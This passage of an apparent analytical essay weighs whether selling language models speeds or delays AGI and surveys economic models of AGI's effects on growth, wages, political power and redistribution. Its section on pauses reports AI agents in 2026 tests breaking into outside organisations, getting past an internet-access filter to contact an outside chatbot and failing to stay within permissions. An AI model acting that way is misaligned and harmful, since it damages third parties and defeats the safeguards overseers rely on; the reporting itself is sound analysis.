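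A falling share of researchers working on alternatives would not be enough to prove Chollet right. If half of a field's 1,000 researchers work on something other than language models, and the field then grows to 10,000 with only 5% on alternatives, 500 people are still working on them. Language models would have delayed those 500 only by taking their best colleagues, their funding or their access to chips. They might also have helped, because investors' enthusiasm for AI has spread to companies founded by critics of language models, including LeCun, Sutton and Chollet.

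### Fewer topics, fewer papers and fewer academics

Deep learning's success had begun to narrow AI research before ChatGPT, so OpenAI's products can't have caused all of the narrowing. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, used the text of research papers to measure the variety of topics in the field. It found that variety had stopped growing in the mid-2010s, and that companies worked on fewer topics than universities but had more influence.

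Products have since influenced what the companies work on. Epoch AI says OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, and thinks market pressure was probably one reason, because a larger training run with the newest methods would have taken longer. In 2026 OpenAI closed its video model, Sora, and its leaders signalled a tighter focus on tools for developers and businesses. If LeCun is right that AGI needs to predict what it sees, closing a video model may have set back progress towards AGI. But Sora was itself a product, and OpenAI can continue the research without selling a video tool.

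Chollet's complaint about publication has better support. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition as well as safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some generative AI papers for six months. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are a newer example. When companies keep their methods secret, other researchers end up repeating their work and can't build on ideas they don't know about.

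Secrets don't always last long, though. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model with comparable reasoning and published the method behind it. If most methods become known within a year, secrecy slows other researchers by months rather than five to ten years. Secrecy matters more for failed experiments, because outsiders never hear about them and may repeat them for a long time.

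The flow of people out of universities is larger. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Some design products, but others do research with far more computing power than a university could give them. The loss is greatest for ideas that no company wants to pursue, because those depend on the researchers who stay at universities.

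Shareholders could push a listed company further towards products. Anthropic has some protection against this, because its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the company will still need enormous sales to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

### How early success creates lock-in

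Economists call it lock-in when a technology's early success makes it hard to switch to another one, even a better one. In 1989, Brian Arthur described how a small early lead can become permanent. Each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next, because more people know how to use it, more suppliers support it and more money goes into improving it.

An invented example shows how this could happen in AI. The next billion dollars spent on language models returns 10, plus 1 for every billion already spent on them. The next billion spent on a rival approach returns 4, plus 2 for every billion already spent on it.

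| Already spent | Return on the next billion, language models | Return on the next billion, rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on either | 10 | 4 |
| $10bn on language models, nothing on the rival | 20 | 4 |
| $10bn on each | 20 | 24 |

A company that always chooses the better immediate return will never fund the rival. The rival would need more than $8bn of investment before another billion spent on it returned more than another billion spent on language models that had already received $10bn. Meanwhile, the language models would keep improving.

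Chips and software can strengthen lock-in. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the machines available at the time. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. An approach that needed a different kind of calculation would run slowly on them, whatever its merits.

Lock-in is weaker in AI than in standard examples such as keyboard layouts, for two reasons. A keyboard layout is hard to replace because millions of people have learned to type on it, whereas someone who asks Claude for a program doesn't care what kind of network writes it. Companies also copy good ideas quickly. Within about a year of o1, every leading developer had a reasoning model. But reasoning models added to language models rather than replacing them, so their spread doesn't show how companies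 would respond to a rival approach that had so far worked only on small problems.

### The expert-systems boom

AI had an earlier commercial boom in the 1980s, when many companies bought expert systems, programs that applied rules researchers had collected from specialists. The best known was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation. It checked customers' orders and worked out which parts a computer needed. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40m a year, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*.

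The 1980s AI boom then collapsed. Engineers had to write and update thousands of rules by hand, and the systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs, disappeared because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. The US defence research agency cut its AI funding, and many researchers stopped using the term "artificial intelligence" in their grant applications.

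Neural network research advanced during the expert systems boom, which is evidence against the idea that commercial success stalls a field by taking money and attention from better ideas. In 1986, at the height of the boom, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their paper on backpropagation, the method researchers still use to train neural networks. Sutton published his learning rule in 1988, and LeCun had a network reading handwritten digits in 1989. The boom also didn't cause neural networks' unpopularity, which began around 1970, long before anyone made money from expert systems.

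Neural networks progressed slowly for the next 20 years, mostly because data and computing power were scarce. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two graphics cards designed for video games. The right approach to image recognition thus needed chips that the video game industry had paid for. More money for neural networks in 1985 would have helped, but it could not have bought those chips.

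This history counts against a delay of five to ten years, but it is only one case. In 1986 a few academics could test a new idea on an ordinary computer, whereas someone with a rival to language models may now need thousands of chips to find out whether it works at scale. Companies that sell language models control many of those chips, although Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers' work.

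### What a fall in investment would do

A collapse of the AI boom could delay AGI more than the boom does. AI companies have promised to buy much more computing power than their current sales can pay for. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at $900.9bn, with $70.7bn due in the year to September 2027. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that about $447.5bn falls due before December 2030, or roughly $105bn a year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that Anthropic will need annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover this spending, and demand for its products may already be nearing saturation.

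Anthropic could survive a bad year or two. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131bn on hand before its flotation and expected to raise about $85bn more from it, before it raised the price. Together these would cover about two years of commitments with no revenue. OpenAI is more exposed. It expects to use up $45bn of cash in 2026 and $40bn in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) adds that OpenAI is counting on revenue tripling to $105bn in 2027.

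The industry's finances are also closely linked. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13bn in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110bn on Amazon's computing services. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon could lose both money on its investment and future computing orders, just when Anthropic needed new funding.

If a slump stopped the growth of computing power for three years but left research on methods unharmed, AGI would arrive roughly 12 to 18 months late. This estimate uses the earlier assumption that better methods account for half to two thirds of progress, which means AI would still make one and a half to two years' worth of progress in that time. The delay would be longer if companies also cut their research staff. They would probably cut work without an obvious product first, which would further narrow the range of research.

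Alternatives to language models could do better in a slump than they did after 1987. Lisp machines were little use for training neural networks, but most of today's AI chips can train many kinds of network, including LeCun's. If chip prices fell, universities and small companies could afford experiments they can't run now. By early December 2026, The Information had reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not it has customers, so a drop in sales could leave its researchers with more chips for a while.

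### Pauses after agents caused harm

Selling AI agents gives developers a reason to make them more independent, and in 2026 some of those agents did serious damage during tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

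OpenAI paused work a second time in September, after an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped the affected run and paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that the company also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in tests.

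After its models breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. The company also said in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

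These pauses delayed some of the training at each company by weeks or perhaps a few months. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, a two-week pause there loses as much progress as Anthropic used to make in four weeks. That is still a small delay, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

Harm can also slow companies by making money harder to raise. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that OpenAI postponed its own flotation, citing public concern about the risks of AI, though some experts suspect it also feared how the market would value its losses. A disaster involving an agent that customers were using could lead governments to impose a much longer stop. Unless governments impose one, competition makes it hard for any company to slow down. According to R&D World, Anthropic wrote in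 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Whether tools could replace the goal

Some people hope that today's products will make AGI unnecessary. Eric Drexler set out a version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited job, such as designing a drug or translating a contract. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do everything people want from AGI, including improving AI itself, without any single system that pursues its own long-term goals.

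The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to enforce a similar choice. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes dangerous AGI as a combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system with one or two of these can be a very good tool. A chess engine is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but not autonomous. He would limit the computing power that companies may use to train and run AI, and make developers strictly liable for systems that combine all three.

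If they are right that tools give most of the benefit, companies have less commercial reason to build AGI once the tools are good enough. Their best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades, and can't do anything else.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already given the main counterargument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was answering earlier proposals to build only tools, but his argument applies equally to Drexler and Aguirre. A tool waits for a person to decide what to do with its answer. If the tool takes one minute and the person takes ten, a company that lets the system act by itself does the job 11 times as fast, and in trading or cyber defence, competitors that keep the person will lose.

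Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which data to collect and how long to think about a problem, and it learns more by choosing well than by taking whatever people give it. Companies would therefore turn tools into agents even if customers were happy with tools.

Over the past three years, products have mostly developed as Branwen predicted. Chatbots that suggested code became agents that write, run and correct it. General models have also overtaken some specialised ones. Google reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems built for mathematics, while in 2025 both Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with general-purpose language models.

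Drexler can reply that a coding agent with a fixed task, a budget and a deadline is still a service, and doesn't need lasting goals of its own. That is a good point about safety, but a weaker reason to expect AGI to be delayed. A company can charge more for an agent that needs fewer instructions and works for longer, so each step towards AGI brings in sales even if no customer asks for AGI. Aguirre is more realistic here, because he expects the market to produce AGI unless governments prevent it. His plan depends on enforcing limits on every major developer, and no government has adopted them.

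### If language models lead to AGI, and if they don't

If improved language models can become AGI, selling them almost certainly brings it closer. Serving customers uses perhaps a quarter or a third of the computing power, but their money, and the investment it attracts, pays for several times that amount. The narrowing of research to language models would do little harm, because they would be the right subject. Commerce could then delay AGI mainly through a financial collapse or a disaster that led governments to intervene.

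If AGI needs an approach that the companies are neglecting, the answer depends on how easily they can move their resources to it. Many of the chips and much of the data and engineering skill would still be useful. The years that talented people had spent on language models would be harder to recover. Commitment to current methods might also delay the first convincing demonstration of the alternative, and the companies have little reason to switch until they see one.

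The probability of each case matters as much as the size of the effect. Suppose sales bring AGI forward by five years if language models are enough and delay it by three if they aren't. Selling the tools then speeds up AGI on average if the chance that language models are enough is above 37.5%, since 0.375 × 5 = 0.625 × 3. Chollet could accept both estimates and still expect a net delay if he put that chance at 20%.

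Part of this trade-off disappears if AI works out how to gain the abilities it lacks, as Patel expects. A language model that could do this research would also help develop neglected approaches, so the money spent on language models would have helped fund their replacement. But the AI would have to judge unfamiliar ideas from small experiments, and a company would have to use scarce chips on an idea that threatened its own product.

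## What AGI would do to growth, work and power

Economists disagree about AI's effects even more than forecasters disagree about when AGI will arrive. One well-known estimate has AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one simulation incomes become infinite before 2060. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap to bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. The models also rest on different assumptions about how much work AI can do.

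### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which describes what happens when part of the economy becomes cheaper to run:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years. In his estimate, AI could help with 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their importance to GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI cuts the labour cost of such a task by about 27%. Labour makes up about 53.5% of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66% gain. MIT Sloan's summary of Acemoglu's paper puts the rise in GDP at about 1%, which is higher because firms also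 invest more.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

Acemoglu's estimate excludes AGI by assuming that AI affects only 4.6% of all tasks. A system that could do most intellectual work would affect far more. Even if AI did every task on his list and eliminated the labour cost completely, the formula would give a gain of 19.9% × 53.5%, or 10.6%, because four fifths of all tasks would stay the same. The formula is also accurate only for small changes. The estimate is therefore a reasonable forecast for tools like those of 2024, but not for AGI.

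*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. For example, productivity growth might double if computing power could produce discoveries in more fields of science. Acemoglu's formula gives a single gain from cheaper tasks and does not include faster discovery.

### If machines can do all the work

At the other extreme are models in which AI can replace people at every task. In ordinary growth models, the supply of workers limits what more machines can achieve. If machines have a weight of one third in a Cobb–Douglas formula, doubling them without adding workers raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). If the machines can also do the workers' part, doubling them doubles output, and their owners can use the extra output to build more machines. Then

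growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose machines replaced every worker in an economy that invests 20% of its output, has capital worth two and a half years' output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. It would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year, so full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. But if the machines produced output equal to their own value each year and their owners reinvested half of it, the economy would grow by 45% a year.

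In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments that AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as growth about ten times as fast as rich countries are used to. Their main reason for expecting it is that people are the one important input investors can't simply buy more of, and AI would change that. Better ideas would add to the effect, because every machine can use the same idea at once. They found explosive growth plausible but thought nobody should be highly confident of it, since regulation or scarce resources could get in the way.

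Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, simulates this process. In the model, investors buy chips, which automate more tasks as software improves, and the extra output pays for more chips. The results depend on how much computing power it takes to automate the average task and the hardest ones. Nobody has measured either, so GATE is more useful for exploring what different assumptions imply than for predicting a growth rate.

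### Why one slow task can limit everything

The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes, but in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) he argues that "weak links" will slow its effects. The tasks AI can't do limit how much it speeds up a whole job, as they do for researchers at AI companies. If an architect spends half her week drawing and half visiting building sites, and AI makes the drawing instant, she can finish at most twice as many buildings.

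Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti apply this to the whole economy. If AI does a set of tasks at no cost, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which makes substitution difficult.

| Work that AI does at no cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
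|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive labour, a third of GDP | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Half of GDP | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

(Jones and Tonetti give 18% for cognitive labour, but their formula comes to 19%. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's argument, gives 19% for half of all inputs, where the formula gives 35%.)

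The table shows why sensible people can reach such different answers. Software adds little under any of these assumptions, but for large shares of GDP the result depends on σ. Economists have little evidence about what σ would be in an economy unlike any that has existed.

The formula also assumes that the people AI replaces do no other work. Suppose cognitive labour, other labour and capital each account for a third of GDP. If all the cognitive workers moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%. Many of them would do those jobs poorly, as many accountants would if they became electricians, so the gain would probably be somewhere between the two figures.

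Jones and Tonetti then simulate how automation spreads over time, including in research. If automation continues as it has in the private sector since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, or 13% in the version Jones presented in May 2026. In this scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

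Their argument has some support from history. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and a roughly 100-million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s. But none of these advances could take over all the remaining human tasks, so the record doesn't show what would happen if AI did.

The calibration is also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that figure falls to 0.1. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and they warn that the numbers may change.

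*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that weak links matter much less once they no longer depend on human labour, because firms can build more machines to deal with them. It expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Jones and Tonetti partly agree, since growth in their model explodes if machines eventually do every task. But if 5% of tasks always need people, the economy has one large gain (3.6-fold in the table) and growth then falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

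If automation continues at its historical pace, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so a forecaster who sees steady growth in 2040 won't be able to tell which one is coming. Growth in the faster simulation would be visible much sooner.

Harm from AI can arrive faster than the benefits. The economy depends on many linked tasks, and an attacker only has to disrupt one of them to cause damage. Jones points out that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even while other bottlenecks keep AI's contribution to GDP small.

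### When pay rises and when it falls

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and they earn more. Jones explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their job can make the rest more valuable. But if AI does a whole job, the way a self-driving car replaces an Uber driver, pay for that job falls.

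*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this for the whole economy. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assumes that machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. In the model, automation pulls wages down by leaving less work that only people can do, but new machines push them up by making people scarce by comparison.

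A toy version of their model shows how this works. Suppose machines work as fast as people on the tasks they can do, and σ is 0.5. The table gives the wage as a multiple of what a worker would produce without machines.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
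| 90% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages can collapse before AI can do everything, though building more machines in time can prevent this. With three machines per worker, people stop being scarce when machines can do 75% of tasks. Beyond that point, the remaining human tasks don't need everyone, so some people compete with machines and nobody can earn more than a machine does. With nine machines per worker, this point comes when machines can do 90% of tasks.

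Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | The same, but sooner |
| Burst, then a long tail | Many tasks at once, with harder ones left over | Collapse, then recover once there are enough machines |

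In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), output grows by about 2% a year under business as usual and up to ten times as fast in the AGI scenarios. Workers' wages could therefore collapse while the economy was growing faster than ever.

Korinek and Suh also find that if land or minerals are scarce, growth eventually stops and wages do even worse. If AI speeds up invention, wages do better. Society could reserve "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, for people, and enough of these would keep wages rising even after machines could do everything. Slowing down automation would help workers too, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output.

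Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is less gloomy about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work, given enough computing power. In their *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) commend him for giving AGI an economic definition.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality, which doesn't. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work to people because they have better uses for their computing power. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does the science, output grows faster than computing power, but never becomes infinite.

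In this economy, a worker's wage depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them. If replacing an hour of a nurse's work would take computing power worth $40 in other uses, no hospital will pay a nurse more than $40 an hour. Computing power keeps its value because it is scarce, so wages don't fall to zero, but they don't rise with the rest of the economy either.

Labour's share of income still falls towards zero. Suppose an economy has one unit of computing power, and replacing all its workers would take one more. Workers receive half of all income. If computing power grows to 99 units, output is 50 times as high and workers earn as much as before, but their share is 1%.

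Restrepo argues that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, because otherwise they could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Some individual workers could still lose a lot. Restrepo also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of such resources.

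The toy table shows how his result and Korinek and Suh's can both be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Wages at full automation are the same as with no automation, so they haven't fallen below Restrepo's floor. But with nine machines per worker, they are a quarter of their peak. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing power, whereas people today already earn more because of machines. We therefore can't infer much from his guarantee about whether their pay will fall.

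The transition also depends on what holds automation back. If chips are scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages keep rising, and workers have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a profession's pay. People whose work AI can't yet do would earn large but temporary wage premiums.

### What has happened to young workers

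The most widely cited evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6–9%.

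Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also compared workers within the same firm, so that a company cutting jobs everywhere wouldn't look like an effect of AI. By this comparison, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Their August 2026 update puts these workers' employment 19% below that of their peers, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement". A gap like this can grow because employers hire fewer people in exposed jobs or more people elsewhere, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared.

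Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard found a similar pattern in 2025, using data on about 285,000 American firms. Junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI compared with firms that didn't, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

Remote work is a competing explanation, because many jobs that are exposed to AI can also be done from home. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large company and found that those who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more feedback on their code, and that younger engineers benefited most. If beginners learn less when everyone works from home, firms have less reason to hire them, regardless of what AI can do.

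The Stanford researchers found the same pattern in occupations that are hard to do remotely, so remote work probably isn't the whole explanation, though it could account for part of the gap. A good test would be to look at jobs that people can do from home but AI does badly. If young people's employment also fell in those jobs, remote work would look more important.

The effects in Denmark appear much smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. In 2025 they reported that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This is consistent with the Stanford result, because an average over all workers can hide a loss for the small group just starting out.

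These studies are weak evidence about AGI's effects, even if AI caused the whole gap. They measure tools that do parts of jobs, while the AGI models describe what happens when people run out of tasks that only they can do. A bad job market for young programmers therefore isn't evidence that everyone's pay is about to fall. Rising pay wouldn't be evidence that workers are safe either, because in the toy table, wages with nine machines per worker peak shortly before they collapse.

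### Who owns the machines, and who needs the citizens

If most income goes to owners of computing power, who owns it will matter far more than it does now. Korinek warns of "unprecedented income concentration" and says that meaning and agency could also become unequally distributed. *Forging a New AGI Social Contract* adds that workers could lose bargaining power and governments could lose tax revenue, but stresses that institutions can prevent this.

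Restrepo's title refers to a related loss. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI their absence would barely affect it. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so people would lose this bargaining power even if they stayed rich.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies listen to workers and customers for similar reasons. Each time an organisation replaces people with AI, it needs them a little less. Competition pushes organisations to do this even if their leaders would prefer not to. The effects also reinforce each other, because companies that earn more from AI can spend more on influencing the government.

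An economy with AGI is often compared to an oil state, where a government funded by oil has less reason to please its taxpayers. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 25% of it in tax, while owners of capital receive the other 40% and pay 15%. Tax revenue is then 21% of national income, and workers provide 71% of it. If labour's share of income falls to 10%, the government can easily keep its revenue at 21% by raising the tax rate on capital to just under 21%, but workers would then provide only 12% of that revenue, which is harder to fix.

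One counterexample is Norway, which became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it already had strong institutions. Retired people are another. They do little paid work and depend heavily on the state, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. Citizens who no longer work could likewise keep their votes and legal rights, and AI could help them understand laws and monitor officials.

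These examples show that people don't need jobs to have political influence. But Norway still depends on its workers, and pensioners live in countries that need younger people's labour, so neither example shows what happens when a state needs almost nobody's labour. AI advisers could help citizens, but only if the companies or governments that run the systems don't also control the advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible danger but don't show how likely it is.

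Their argument also requires more than the invention of AGI. AI would have to replace people in government offices, police forces and armies, as well as in companies. If those institutions adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, citizens would have years to use their present influence to protect themselves.

### Ways to share the gains

A richer economy would at least make sharing easier. If output tripled and governments divided a tenth of it equally among everyone, each person would receive 30% of today's average income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho compare the main proposals for distributing the money, leaving aside how a state would raise it. The proposals differ in what people receive and how easily someone could take it away later.

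| Proposal | What people get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | The same regular payment for everyone | A later government can cut it |
| Negative income tax | A payment that shrinks as earnings rise | Reduces the reward for working |
| Universal basic capital | A stake in companies or a fund | Some people may sell their stake or lose money |
| Public ownership of computing power | A share of what the computers earn | Gives the government great power over AI |
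| Slower automation | More years of good wages | Costs output, and other countries may not slow down |

With a negative income tax, the government might guarantee $20,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earned $20,000 would receive another $10,000, and someone who earned $40,000 would receive nothing. If nobody could find paid work, everyone would get the full $20,000 and the scheme would become a basic income. It therefore suits a government that doesn't know how many jobs AI will replace.

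Google DeepMind has published a research paper and an essay, both called *Economic Policy for AGI*. The paper assesses 24 policies and recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. The assessment used an automated system of several AI agents, so the ranking may partly reflect the agents' biases. In the essay, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge 11 policies on whether they protect people's welfare and their say in society, whether they would work in several different futures, and whether governments could implement them. The essay appears on the site of the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind launched the institute in September 2026 to discuss questions such as how to give everyone a stake in growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

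Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment. In a milder scenario, the policy would start with more generous unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, governments would need new taxes and new ways to share the money, such as a basic income or a national investment fund. Anthropic is less certain about this second scenario. Anthropic and Google would presumably have to pay a large part of such taxes, so their support would be more convincing if they proposed a rate.

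In *Universal Basic Capital*, Berggruen and Gardels propose that everyone own part of the AI economy. Shares are probably harder for a later government to take away than an annual payment, and their value grows with the companies. But owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's co-founders control most shareholder votes, so giving every American a few of its shares would spread the profits without giving them much say in what the company does.

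Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) examine several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality and job losses in the United States, and conclude that policies suited to many scenarios would be especially valuable. This favours measures that respond automatically, such as a negative income tax, over those that depend on a particular forecast. A fund that invests in AI companies before they replace most workers would also be useful in many scenarios, but it could lose a lot of public money if AI fell short of expectations.

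Most of these proposals share income only within one country. Korinek thinks the challenge is most severe for the global distribution of income. If an American company's AI replaced call-centre workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government would lose the income tax they paid and might have no way to tax the company's profits. An American basic income wouldn't help those workers, and American voters would have to be persuaded to pay for one that did.
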